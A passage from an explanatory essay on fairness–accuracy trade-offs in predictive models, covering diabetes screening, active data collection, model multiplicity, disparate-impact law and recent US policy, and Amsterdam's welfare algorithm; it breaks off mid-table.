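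In a follow-up paper, *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) asked how much these errors matter. They valued detecting a case of diabetes at 70 times the cost of a screening, which puts the cut-off for screening at a risk of 1/70, or about 1.4%. Screening a patient with a 2% risk then yields an average gain of 70 × 0.02 − 1 = 0.4 times the cost of a screening. The gain is small because the patient's risk is close to the cut-off, and the two models disagree only about patients with risks close to it.

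| | Same advice from both models | Average gain per person from using race, as a share of the cost of one screening |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 84% | 7.7% |
| White | 93% | 1.6% |
| Hispanic | 96% | 0.05% |
| Black | 97% | 0.04% |

If a screening costs 100 dollars, using race is worth less than 8 dollars per Asian patient and about 1.50 dollars per person overall. Coots and colleagues conclude that these benefits may not outweigh any important reasons to avoid using race, such as patients' trust in doctors. The whole gain for Asian patients goes to the 16% whose advice changes, though, and they gain about 50 dollars each. The result also assumes that everyone who would benefit can be screened. If there were only enough money to screen the riskiest half of Americans, the risk cut-off would rise to about 6%, and the gain for racial minorities would be about ten times as large.

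Race can also improve a prediction by compensating for poor records. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History* (2022) examined the records of 522,105 primary care patients and found that how often and how fully doctors recorded family history varied with patients' race, ethnicity and language. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two racial groups have a family history of cancer, and doctors have recorded 90% of these cases in one group but only half in the other. Among patients with nothing on record, 1.1% of the first group and 5.3% of the second actually have such a history, but a model blind to race treats them as equally safe.

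In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) found that adjusting for race improved predictions of colorectal cancer and raised the share of Black participants in the high-risk group. Race here marks missing information, not biology, and the adjustment would be needed less if doctors recorded family history equally well for everyone.

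However, adjusting for race does not correct biased labels. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a race-aware model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed diabetes, it underestimated how common the disease was, as measured by blood tests and diagnoses together. The underestimate was largest for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race helps when the features are worse for one group but the labels are accurate. When the labels themselves are worse for one group, including race can help the model learn the errors in them.

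### Whether support for blindness survives its consequences

In July 2020, Nyarko and colleagues tested whether people value blindness for its own sake or for its expected results. They asked a representative sample of 1,009 Americans to choose between two tools for predicting defendants' pretrial risk, one that ignored race and one that used it. Other participants answered the same question about gender. With no further information, 90% of those asked about race preferred the blind tool, and 76% of those asked preferred it strongly. Of those asked about gender, 65% preferred the blind tool.

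Some participants first read a short argument that ignoring race or gender could harm the group in question. The argument about race was that police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go, so three prior arrests indicate less danger in a Black defendant than in a white one. On a scale from −3 (strongly for the blind tool) to 3 (strongly against it), the average answer moved close to zero for both race and gender. Answers from samples of 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers shifted by similar amounts.

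Other participants saw only release rates. The race-blind tool always released half of each group, while the tool that used race released between 30% and 70% of Black defendants. Support for using race rose with the share of Black defendants released. When that share was below half, people answered much as they did when given no information, which suggests they had expected a tool that used race to be harsher on Black defendants.

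These results are good evidence that many people do not treat ignoring race as an absolute principle. They are weaker evidence that people are indifferent once they know the consequences, because an average near zero could also come from two groups with opposing views. The written argument also described the tool that ignored race as inaccurate and discriminatory, and many participants who changed sides mentioned better predictions. Release rates alone never raised support for using race as much as the argument did.

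Nyarko and colleagues suggest that policymakers build both models and use the group-aware one only if it is better for the protected group, although they note that it is unclear whether this is legal. Under this rule, policymakers would use the race-aware model for diabetes. In the loan example with biased records, they would use the blind model if a loan counts as a benefit, because B gets 70 more loans under that model. If benefit is measured by the applicant's later credit score, they would use the group-aware model, because a middle-band borrower loses 15 points on average, by the figures Liu and colleagues used.

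## Collecting more data about the disadvantaged group

Active fairness means collecting more information about people, usually those in the group the model serves worst, to reduce disparities without losing accuracy. A lender might do this when it cannot predict well enough from the information it has. The approach can work because new features expand the set of available models. It relies on the value judgement that collecting the information is harmless to the people who supply it, or at least justified despite the harm.

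### More cases or more features

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, argue that developers should find out why a model serves one group worse before they constrain it. They split each group's expected error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

A model's prediction error can be divided into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction from the available features. Statistical bias, which is unrelated to label bias, is the error added when the training method's typical prediction differs from the best one. Variance is the error added when a model trained on one particular sample departs from that typical prediction. For yes-or-no predictions the parts are weighted, because when the typical prediction is wrong, a model that departs from it is right. The gap in error between two groups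 is the sum of the differences in each part, and each difference has its own remedy.

| Part that differs | Usual cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The model is too simple to fit both groups | A more flexible model |
| Variance | One group has too few cases, or more varied ones | More cases |
| Noise | The features reveal less about one group's outcomes | More features |

In the loan example, the lender knows the true repayment rate in each band, so all its errors are noise. It is wrong about 21% of applicants in A and 24.5% in B, and a million more records of the same kind would not change either figure. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can close the expected gap without new information or added bias or variance. A fairness constraint in this situation equalises error rates by making some predictions worse.

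Chen and colleagues found that increasing the training data for an income model from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. By fitting a curve to results from smaller samples, they estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 4 percentage points in false negative rates and 8 in false positive rates. The false negative gap was much wider in managerial jobs, where the model missed 41% of well-paid women and 16% of well-paid men, than in other jobs, where it missed 54% and 46%. Chen and colleagues suggest dividing managerial jobs into finer categories, which requires more detail about each person's job rather than data on more women.

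They set aside historical bias in labels, which collecting more data of the same kind cannot correct. If a lender's records list a third of the repayers in B's middle band as defaulters, more records with the same fault will only make the lender more confident in the wrong repayment rate.

### When a new feature helps

Dutta and colleagues give an exact condition for a new feature to make a group's outcomes easier to tell apart, as measured by Chernoff information. Their Theorem 3 states that this quantity rises if and only if

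I(X′; Y | X, group) > 0

where X is the existing features, X′ the new one and Y the label. The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, or how much the new feature reveals about the outcome to someone who already knows the others. A feature that merely repeats or recombines existing ones adds nothing.

They extend their exam example with a second test for the disadvantaged group, on which unqualified people average 1 and qualified people average 2. The group's lowest possible error rate falls from 6.7% to 5.7%. If the examiners also require equal opportunity, the error rate is 7.3% with the second test and 9.1% without it. Fairness therefore still lowers accuracy, but by 1.6 percentage points instead of 2.4.

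Suppose the lender asks B's 80 low-band applicants for their bank account histories. It uses the histories to identify and approve 20 people, 12 of whom (60%) repay. Only 4 of the other 60 would have repaid. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the lender asked everyone in the low band and the histories were equally informative about A.

| | Bands only | Histories from B's low band | Histories from both low bands |
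|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.3% | 78.7% | 79.5% |
| Approval rate in A and B | 80% and 60% | 80% and 70% | 85% and 70% |
| Repayers approved in A and B | 94.0% and 84.5% | 94.0% and 96.1% | 98.5% and 96.1% |
| Defaulters approved in A and B | 51.5% and 34.0% | 51.5% and 42.3% | 57.6% and 42.3% |
| People who disclose in A and B | 0 and 0 | 0 and 80 | 160 and 80 |

Asking applicants in B's low band to show the lender their accounts raises accuracy and narrows all three gaps. But 80 people in B have to do this, 60 of them are refused anyway, and nobody in A discloses anything.

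Theorem 3 does not guarantee even this much. If the histories had instead split the 80 people into 20 who repay at a rate of 40% and 60 who repay at a rate of 13%, they would satisfy the condition, but everyone would stay below the 50% cut-off. The lender would have looked through 80 people's accounts without changing any decisions.

New data can also change which rule is most accurate under a fairness constraint. Suppose the lender must equalise approval rates after reading the histories. The low-band applicants it still refuses in B now have only a 7% chance of repaying, so approving them reduces accuracy more than refusing middle-band applicants in A. The most accurate way to reach parity is now to level down by refusing 80 people in A, 48 of whom would have repaid. Accuracy under parity still rises, from 75.9% without the histories to 77.1% with them.

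### Asking until the model is sure

Active-fairness methods decide how much information to collect about each person. In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) compare this to hospital doctors ordering tests until they are confident of a diagnosis. One of their methods sets how many features to collect for each group. The other collects features for each person until the estimated probability crosses an upper or lower limit, further features stop helping, or none are left.

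They compared both with an older way of equalising error rates, deciding some cases in the better-predicted group at random. For the same average number of features per person, the active methods mostly produced fewer false positives and false negatives. This was a modest benchmark, because randomising discards information the decision-maker already has. The active methods also need every feature for everyone in the training data, so only later applicants can be asked fewer questions.

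Bakker, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2019), in *On Fairness in Budget-Constrained Decision Making*, derive the stopping points from a formula:

limits = ½ ± ½√(1 − 4βμ)

Here μ is the group's base rate and β is the target false negative rate, adapted to scores. This adapted rate is the average probability that the model gives to the wrong outcome for people whose true outcome is positive. With a target of 20%, the lender would stop asking someone in A once the estimate rose above 84% or fell below 16%. For someone in B, the limits would be 88% and 12%. The lender has to be surer about applicants in B, and may have to ask them more, only because fewer of them repay.

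In one test, Bakker and colleagues divided Mexican households into eight groups by age, location and whether they had children, and predicted which households were poor. The groups' false negative rates ranged from 31% to 56% with every feature, and from 44% to 54% with a budget of a quarter of the features. The range narrowed mostly because error rates rose in the groups that the full model predicted best.

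Neither paper measures how the questions affect the people who answer them. Noriega-Campero and colleagues count every feature as one unit of cost and leave monetary, privacy and opportunity costs to future work. Bakker and colleagues let costs differ between features and say these can include privacy, but each feature has the same cost for every person, and their main experiments set every cost to 1. A follow-up paper, *Fair enough* (Bakker, Valdés and colleagues, 2020), describes its method as "redistributing the budget across individuals". This wording treats questions as a resource, and being asked more of them as getting more of the decision-maker's attention.

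### The surveillance objection

Cooper and Abrams think of the same questions as a burden. They make three objections, which need different answers.

There are two objections to collecting more data about the disadvantaged group. The first is that data collection is often a form of surveillance and therefore not a neutral technical step. The second is that the burden falls on people whom institutions already watch most. In the United States, these have included Black activists from Martin Luther King to Black Lives Matter, Japanese Americans during the Second World War, and Muslims since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Collecting more data only from disadvantaged groups makes those groups do the work of producing a fair model and leaves the advantaged group with relatively more privacy than before.

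The third objection is that disclosing the same information can harm some people far more than others. A question about gender, for example, burdens transgender people more because they face discrimination when they reveal their gender identity. Cooper and Abrams raise this objection to Bakker and colleagues' assumption that disclosure burdens everyone equally.

The loan example shows how much that assumption can matter. Collecting the histories prevents four wrong decisions, so asking 80 people is worthwhile only if the average disclosure does less than a twentieth of the harm of a wrong decision. If each disclosure does a fiftieth of that harm, the total equals the harm of 1.6 wrong decisions, and the lender should ask. But if the harm is 0.3 of a wrong decision for ten of the 80, perhaps because their payments reveal medical treatment related to a gender transition, the total rises to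 4.4 and the lender should not ask.

Cooper and Abrams suggest treating surveillance as a constraint on the problem and asking how much of it is tolerable for a gain in fairness. The answer might be none, or only enough to collect a few highly informative features. In an earlier paper, Cooper wrote that extra collection would "almost certainly not be fair" for mortgages but might be more tolerable in health care. The earlier paper does not argue for this distinction, and some of the best evidence for collecting more data comes from lending.

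### Replies to the objection

People also suffer harm when lenders know little or nothing about them. *Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2019) cites a US government survey in which about one household in seven had an unmet need for small loans, often because its members had little or no formal credit history. Most of these households had regular income and typically paid their bills on time. A lender that respects their privacy by never asking about those bills will keep refusing them loans.

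Cai and colleagues calculate which applicants a lender should screen when screening uses money that the lender could have lent. The best people to screen are those near the cut-off, for whom new information could change the decision. In a test on 1,000 German credit records, a loan cost $1,000, screening an applicant cost $100 and the budget was $150,000. The lender had to deliver at least $50,000 of benefit to people who did not own their homes. Screening raised the total benefit from $102,000 to $119,000.

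That gain depends on assuming that the lender initially knows only the group average for non-owners, although the dataset contains as much information about each of them as about everyone else. The calculation also includes the lender's screening costs but not the applicant's loss of privacy. It is good evidence that having too little data can waste a lender's money and exclude good borrowers, but it does not show whether those losses outweigh the burden of disclosure.

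Dutta and colleagues reply mainly by appealing to consent. They distinguish the surveillance of whole populations from decisions in which a person seeks an opportunity, such as a job candidate who wants an interview or a patient in pain who wants more tests. The distinction is sound, and it separates a loan application from most of Cooper and Abrams's historical examples. But the reply assumes that the institution handles the data properly and that people are in a position to refuse.

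In the loan example, an optional request would be better than a compulsory one. The lender already refuses everyone in B's low band, so nobody there loses a loan by staying silent. If applicants know what their accounts would show, the 20 with good histories can share them and the other 60 can keep theirs private, with the same gain in accuracy. An optional request can do more harm in the middle band, where the lender currently approves everyone. Once applicants with good histories volunteer them, silence starts to look like a bad sign, and people who would have got a loan without sharing their histories may now have to share them to get one.

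Dutta and colleagues also point out that an institution can collect the extra features from everyone. This answers the complaint about unequal burdens but strengthens the first objection, since 240 people in the loan example disclose instead of 80. In return, 24 more repayers in A get loans. A lender that judged fairness only by the gap in approval rates would prefer to ask B alone, because asking both groups leaves a gap of 15 points instead of 10. It would then keep A's approval rate down by not finding out who in A would repay.

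A lender could instead compensate people for disclosing, with a payment or a lower interest rate. But a payment puts the most pressure on those who need money most, and a flat sum is too little for people who would be in danger if they disclosed.

Sometimes nobody has to disclose anything new. Smith and colleagues made property taxes fairer by using public Census data about neighbourhoods. This works when the missing information is about a place. Neighbourhood data would not help the lender if the 20 good borrowers and the other 60 live on the same streets.

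### Data about group membership

Account histories help a lender predict repayment, while data on race, health or sexual orientation can help check whether a model treats groups differently. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed developers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Developers also had to restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they corrected the bias or the data's retention period ended.

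In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament and national governments revised before it took effect in July 2026.

Safeguards like these limit the reuse of sensitive data, which is much of the danger in collecting it, but some people will still find disclosure harder than others. How many people have to disclose depends on what the data are for. A lender can estimate the gap in approval rates if a representative sample of applicants state their group, but it needs to know every applicant's group to apply a separate cut-off or stopping point to each one.

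## Who has to justify the loss

Calling a loss of accuracy the "cost of fairness" makes the most accurate model the starting point, but the same trade-off curve can be read from the other end. In the original loan example, the lender loses 2.4 percentage points of accuracy by moving from its most accurate rule to equal approval rates. A lender that started with equal approval rates and moved the other way would gain 2.4 points of accuracy but open a 20-point gap between the groups, and that gap could be called the "cost of accuracy".

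The starting point can decide what happens when the evidence is incomplete, even though it doesn't change the arithmetic, because people usually expect whoever proposes a change to justify it. In the example with biased records, the lender may not know whether approving B's middle band would make its decisions more accurate. The lender keeps refusing the band if those who want fairer approval rates have to prove their case, but if those who want to refuse the band have to prove theirs, the lender approves it until an audit shows that the records are right.

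*Fair-Enough AI* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2025) describes a court choosing between three risk scores. Option A is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk posed by Black and male defendants. Option B has no such bias but makes slightly more errors about everyone. Option C is as accurate as A and as even-handed as B, but it needs more sensitive personal data. None of the three is a natural baseline. Bambauer and Zarsky argue that where the law sets no priority, a model is "fair enough" if its developer has deliberately weighed these values, since critics can always find some measure on which a model does badly. They still want regulators to act against tools that are needlessly biased or inaccurate. The weakness of their standard is that the developer often profits from the result and, even after careful reasoning, may give other people's interests too little weight.

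### When accuracy is a reasonable default

Starting from accuracy is easiest to defend when errors hurt the people being scored. In the figures Liu and colleagues used, low-band borrowers lose 105 credit-score points on average, so anyone who proposes lending to 40 more of them should explain why the loans would be good for them. The same reasoning applies to patients who might receive the wrong treatment.

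Expecting people who want a fairer model to justify the lost accuracy is harder to defend when the errors mainly hurt the organisation that uses the model. Banks usually need a higher chance of repayment to break even than borrowers do, as Liu and colleagues assume. Refusing an applicant who falls between the two break-even points protects the lender's money but denies the applicant a loan that would probably have improved their credit record. The lender may still have a good reason to refuse, since its losses could raise interest rates for everyone else, a concern Bambauer and Zarsky also raise. But this is a claim about the lender's own business, and the lender has the accounts that could support it.

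### Several models with the same accuracy

Developers often face no trade-off, because many different models reach nearly the same accuracy while making different mistakes. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), by Black, Koepke and colleagues, applies the idea to discrimination law. In a review of the article for the legal scholarship journal Jotwell, Paul Ohm explains that developers stop when a model is accurate enough for their purposes. If they kept adjusting settings, features or data, they would probably find other models about as accurate, some with smaller disparities.

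Suppose the lender trains two versions of its model on the same new employment records, changing only a technical setting. Each version refuses 40 middle-band applicants, of whom 28 would have defaulted and 12 would have repaid.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-band applicants refused in A and B | 10 and 30 | 30 and 10 |
| Accuracy | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Approval rate in A and B | 78.75% and 45% | 76.25% and 55% |
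| Gap in approval rates | 33.75 points | 21.25 points |

If the lender trained only the first version, it could truthfully say that it had found no more accurate model. But the two versions are equally accurate, and having trained one first is no reason to prefer it. The choice matters to applicants because, although both versions make the same total number of mistakes, the second approves 20 more people in B and 20 fewer in A.

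Multiplicity does not always remove the trade-off. A constraint cannot raise the highest accuracy available, and if a single best model exists and the lender has already found it, every fairer model is less accurate. The lender is in this position when the three bands are the only information it has. Ohm accepts that the trade-off may be real for such ideal models but says nobody builds them in practice.

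A gain in fairness can also disappear on new data. Suppose 100 models all have a true gap of 20 points. In a test on 800 applicants from A and 200 from B, chance alone moves the measured gap by about 3.7 points in a typical sample. If the developer tested each model on a separate sample of that size, the smallest of the 100 measured gaps would average about 11 points, but the model that looked fairest would still have a 20-point gap in use. The effect would be smaller if all the models were tested on the same sample, because their chance errors would be partly correlated, but the developer would still need fresh data to check the chosen model. Chance affects measured accuracy too. On 1,000 test cases, a model that is truly 79.9% accurate will usually score between 77.4% and 82.4%.

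Searching for a less discriminatory model takes staff time and computing power, and there is always another model to try. No developer could therefore show that it had met a requirement to find the least discriminatory model possible. A requirement to make a reasonable search would be easier to enforce, though someone would have to decide what is reasonable.

### How small a loss is too small to matter

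Even after a search, people can disagree about whether two models are equally accurate. One such dispute concerned Upstart, an American company whose model prices and approves loans. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that a fictional graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, was offered a more expensive loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Bambauer and Zarsky object that the test used only three profiles and that the universities differ in entrance scores and graduates' careers. They ask whether the charge of racial bias would still hold if Howard graduates were offered the same rates as graduates of the University of Idaho, which is mostly white and has similar entrance scores.

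An independent monitor later examined Upstart's model and proposed changes that would reduce disparities. Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer who served in the Biden White House, recounts that Upstart refused the changes because they would make the model worse at predicting defaults and early repayment. The monitor replied in 2024 that the drop was "so small as to not be meaningful" in real lending. In the monitor's view, the law requires a company to accept a small loss of measured accuracy if the altered model would serve its business equally well.

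The principle is reasonable, because a company has no legitimate interest in a statistical difference that never affects its results. But a small change in accuracy can come with a serious change for a few people. If the lender in the loan example accepted a loss of one percentage point in accuracy, it could approve 16 low-band applicants in B and narrow the original gap from 20 points to 12, but about 13 of those 16 would default. Whether a loss is negligible therefore depends on what happens to the borrowers and the money, which accuracy alone does not measure.

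### The legal tests

US law already divides the burden of justification between the two sides. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient reason, even if nobody intended the harm. The Supreme Court established this in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about a power company that required a high school diploma and two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate and were unrelated to how well people did the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and the Court confirmed in 2015 that it applies to housing.

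Bains sets out the usual three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the practice causes a statistically significant disparity.
2. The defendant shows that the practice is necessary for a valid purpose. In employment this is called business necessity.
3. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose.

If the doctrine applied to the lender, its original rule would probably pass the second step, because the bands predict repayment. A plaintiff who proposed equal approval rates would struggle at the third step, because equalizing the rates adds 32 defaults. But a plaintiff who found the second version of the employment model would have a strong case against a lender using the first, because accuracy doesn't justify a disparity that an equally accurate model would avoid.

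That model is difficult for an outsider to find. Ohm points out that a plaintiff would need the company's training data, a copy of its training set-up, and the time and money to search. Black and colleagues therefore want defendants, who can search most cheaply, to show at the second step that they looked for alternatives during development. They found some precedent for this, though courts have not widely adopted it.

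The test leaves open which disparity should count. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, note that a model that satisfies one group measure typically fails another, and that the doctrine offers little guidance on choosing between them. They also think AI undermines the old assumption that greater accuracy goes with smaller disparities. The requirements in *Griggs* caused both mistakes and disparities, so removing them could reduce both. But a more accurate model may widen disparities if it gets better at detecting the effects of past inequality.

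European Union law gives accuracy less protection. Under the Race Equality Directive of 2000, once a claimant has established facts that suggest indirect discrimination, the defendant must prove that the practice pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In a 2015 case, a Bulgarian electricity company had hung meters six or seven metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district, compared with about 1.7 metres elsewhere, to prevent tampering. The EU's Court of Justice told the Bulgarian court to ask whether other measures would work as well and, even if none would, whether the harm to residents was out of proportion to the company's aims. By the same reasoning, a lender could lose even if no less discriminatory model is as accurate, because its gain in accuracy is too small to justify the disparity.

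### US policy since April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". That December the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money, without first asking for public comment.

Credit followed on 22 April 2026, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule, effective 21 July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The Bureau argues, as quoted in Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, that the Act lacks the language about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes. Lenders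 still have to follow state law, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states with strict rules.

In June 2026 the administration turned to the second step of the test. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the federal guidelines on employment discrimination are unconstitutional. In its view, the law forbids only practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination", and an employer only has to show that a practice "rationally serves a valid business purpose". Almost any model that predicts better than chance would meet that standard. Under the opinion, plaintiffs must also prove that a practice is unreasonable, according to the National Law Review (2026). A second opinion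 reached the same conclusion about the credit statute as the Bureau had.

These opinions do not bind the courts and, as Banks and colleagues point out, cannot override *Griggs* or the 1991 legislation. Private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still bring disparate-impact cases under federal statutes, so the main change so far is in what federal agencies will enforce.

The administration has also opposed state laws on AI. In a second order, in December 2025, it named a 2024 Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination and suggested that the law could "force AI models to produce false results". Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over the law on 9 April 2026, and later that month the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement, as Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

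Colorado replaced the law in May, before it had taken effect. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can get an explanation, correct false personal data and ask for a human to review the decision. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) notes that the new law omits the earlier requirement for bias audits and a provision on diversity that the Justice Department had challenged. The new law does not require a lender that rejects an applicant to look for a fairer model.

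In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, published a proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It states that AI companies have led customers to expect accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its system towards another objective may be deceiving them. Complying with a state law would not be a defence, and the FTC argues that federal law overrides state laws that conflict with this policy. The public could comment until 31 July.

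### Whether fairness rules produce false results

The best argument for the government's position is that people who consult a risk score expect the best available estimate, and they may decide badly if the developer has altered it without telling them. The COMPAS predictions that Jørgensen and colleagues lowered for African-American defendants could mislead a judge in this way.

A second argument is about equal treatment. The Justice Department contends in a complaint, quoted in Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, that a duty to prevent unequal outcomes "effectively requires" developers to use characteristics such as race and sex. The loan example supports this claim for demographic parity, because the lender can reach parity only by treating equally risky applicants in A and B differently or by approving everyone or no one.

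Neither argument covers every way of reducing a disparity. If the lender changes only its cut-off, each applicant's estimated chance of repaying stays the same and nobody receives a false estimate. If it switches between two equally accurate models, it gives up no accuracy. If the labels are biased, the original output, rather than the adjusted one, may be false. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. That claim would be wrong, as the property-tax results show, although some attempts do reduce accuracy.

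The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law objects in *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026) that the FTC cites no case in which complying with an AI law led a company to deceive anyone. This is a serious gap in a policy meant to protect consumers. The group also objects that such systems cannot reliably forecast human behaviour, which is a weaker argument. The lender cannot know which middle-band applicants will repay, but its estimate that 60% of them will is still correct and useful.

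The group also warns that a company could be accused of deception for fixing a tenant-screening system that accepts white applicants and rejects similar Black ones. If the applicants are alike in everything that matters to a landlord, the fix brings the system closer to what the landlord asked for, so the FTC's theory should not apply to it. But the company might not feel safe relying on that. Arnold & Porter, in *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), expects industry to complain that the proposal never clearly defines "accuracy" or "ideological objectives". Companies could avoid liability by disclosing what their systems are designed to do, but the law firm says it is unclear whether a statement that outputs comply with discrimination law would be enough.

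### Voluntary efforts to reduce disparities

Banks and colleagues, writing in the *Stanford Law Review Online* in September 2026, fear that the Supreme Court's insistence on colour-blindness, the principle that institutions must not take race into account, could prevent companies from making their models fairer even when no law requires it. They think this threat could outlast the Trump administration.

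Banks and colleagues rely mainly on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done better than Black ones, and the Supreme Court held that discarding the results discriminated against those who had passed. In April 2026, in *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Court narrowed a voting-rights test based on racial effects and shifted the focus to present-day intentional discrimination. Banks and colleagues imagine an employer who finds that a hiring model selects white applicants at a much higher rate, and either retrains it on reweighted data or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. Under *Ricci*'s reasoning, a court could treat either response as racial discrimination.

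A model can produce a racial disparity through proxies such as where people shop, without anyone considering race until they try to reduce the disparity. Under a strict colour-blind rule, a company could therefore use the first model it happened to train without challenge, but would need a legal defence for choosing an equally accurate model because its racial gap was smaller.

The Court has not gone that far. *Callais* concerned electoral districts, not the employment and housing statutes. Bains reads *Ricci* narrowly, as a case about a city that had not properly checked whether its exam was job-related or whether a better alternative existed. He argues that disparate-impact law requires companies to remove unjustified barriers, not to select anyone by race. Legal scholars disagree about whether adjusting an algorithm to reduce racial bias counts as classifying people by race.

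The timing in *Ricci* may also matter. New Haven discarded the results after candidates had spent months preparing for the exam and had taken it. A company that compares models before anyone applies takes no result away from anyone, so it has a legal as well as a practical reason to look for a fairer model during development.

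## How these assumptions combine into unfair results, and how to test for it

A lender can choose a standard fairness measure, score its models against repayment records and adopt the most accurate model that passes, and still harm the people it meant to help. This is the emergent unfairness that Cooper and Abrams describe. Three conditions define it more exactly:

1. A developer uses a method to make decisions fairer, and the method's chosen fairness measure improves.
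2. The new decisions wrong some people, or leave them worse off, by a moral standard that the measure leaves out.
3. The harm comes from one of the method's assumptions, so a different assumption would have avoided it.

Judged by credit scores, the lender's move to equal approval rates meets all three conditions, because it turns B's average gain in credit score into a loss. The lender assumed that every approval helps the borrower. Someone who values access to credit more than credit scores might not call the result unfair, so anyone who alleges emergent unfairness has to state their moral standard.

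Emergent unfairness differs from a coding error because the code works as its designers intended. If a programmer mistakenly swapped the two groups' names, the lender would approve the extra applicants in A, and correcting the code would solve the problem.

Biased data can cause unfairness before anyone tries to make a model fairer, as when the 14 wrong labels lead the lender to refuse B's middle band. The unfairness is emergent when a fairness method relies on the same records. If the lender requires equal opportunity on those records, it closes the recorded gap, but partly by refusing middle-band applicants in A who are no riskier than the people it approves in B.

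Emergent unfairness also differs from a conflict between fairness measures, which is a mathematical fact regardless of anyone's values. Failing a second measure is unfair only if there is a reason to care about that measure in the particular case.

### The general argument

Cooper made the general argument in 2020, and Cooper and Abrams developed it the following year. It has three premises and a conclusion:

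1. The case for using a fairness method rests on normative assumptions as well as mathematical ones.
2. Researchers usually state their mathematical assumptions but not their normative ones.
3. Once someone states the normative assumptions, they can turn out to conflict with the method's own aim.
4. A method with a sound proof and a better fairness score can therefore make decisions less fair without its designers noticing.

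The first premise is hard to dispute, since no theorem establishes that equal approval rates are fair. The second is a claim about what researchers usually do, and there is little evidence for it. Cooper describes the 2020 paper as preliminary and not exhaustive, and both papers use selected examples instead of a sample. Some of the examples state their premises openly. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, for instance, stated that they counted only immediate effects, though that may be a bad assumption.

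*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane et al., 2022) reports that, of 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, 15% explained how the work met a need in society and 1% discussed its possible harms. This supports the view that the field rarely discusses values. But most of these papers were not about fairness, and a paper can mention a social need without stating what it assumes about justice. The study therefore does not show how often researchers who study the trade-off between fairness and accuracy leave their premises unstated.

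The third premise covers some conflicts that are more serious than others. Distrusting labels in training but trusting them in evaluation is nearly contradictory. Asking disadvantaged people for more data conflicts with the aim of helping them only if the burden outweighs the benefit.

The conclusion is only that a fairness method *can* do harm. Neither paper measures what happened to people after an organisation adopted such a method. Evidence of actual harm has to come from tests of systems on real cases.

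### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam built and tested such a system after a national scandal. As Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts, the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and it resigned in 2021. Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, was meant to choose which welfare applications the city would investigate. Investigators can demand bank records or visit a person's home unannounced, and more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found real problems.

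The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Journalists later obtained the model and persuaded the city to run tests on the confidential data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the results. The table gives the original model's results by citizenship. A person is "wrongly flagged" if the model selects their application and it did not need investigating.

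| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
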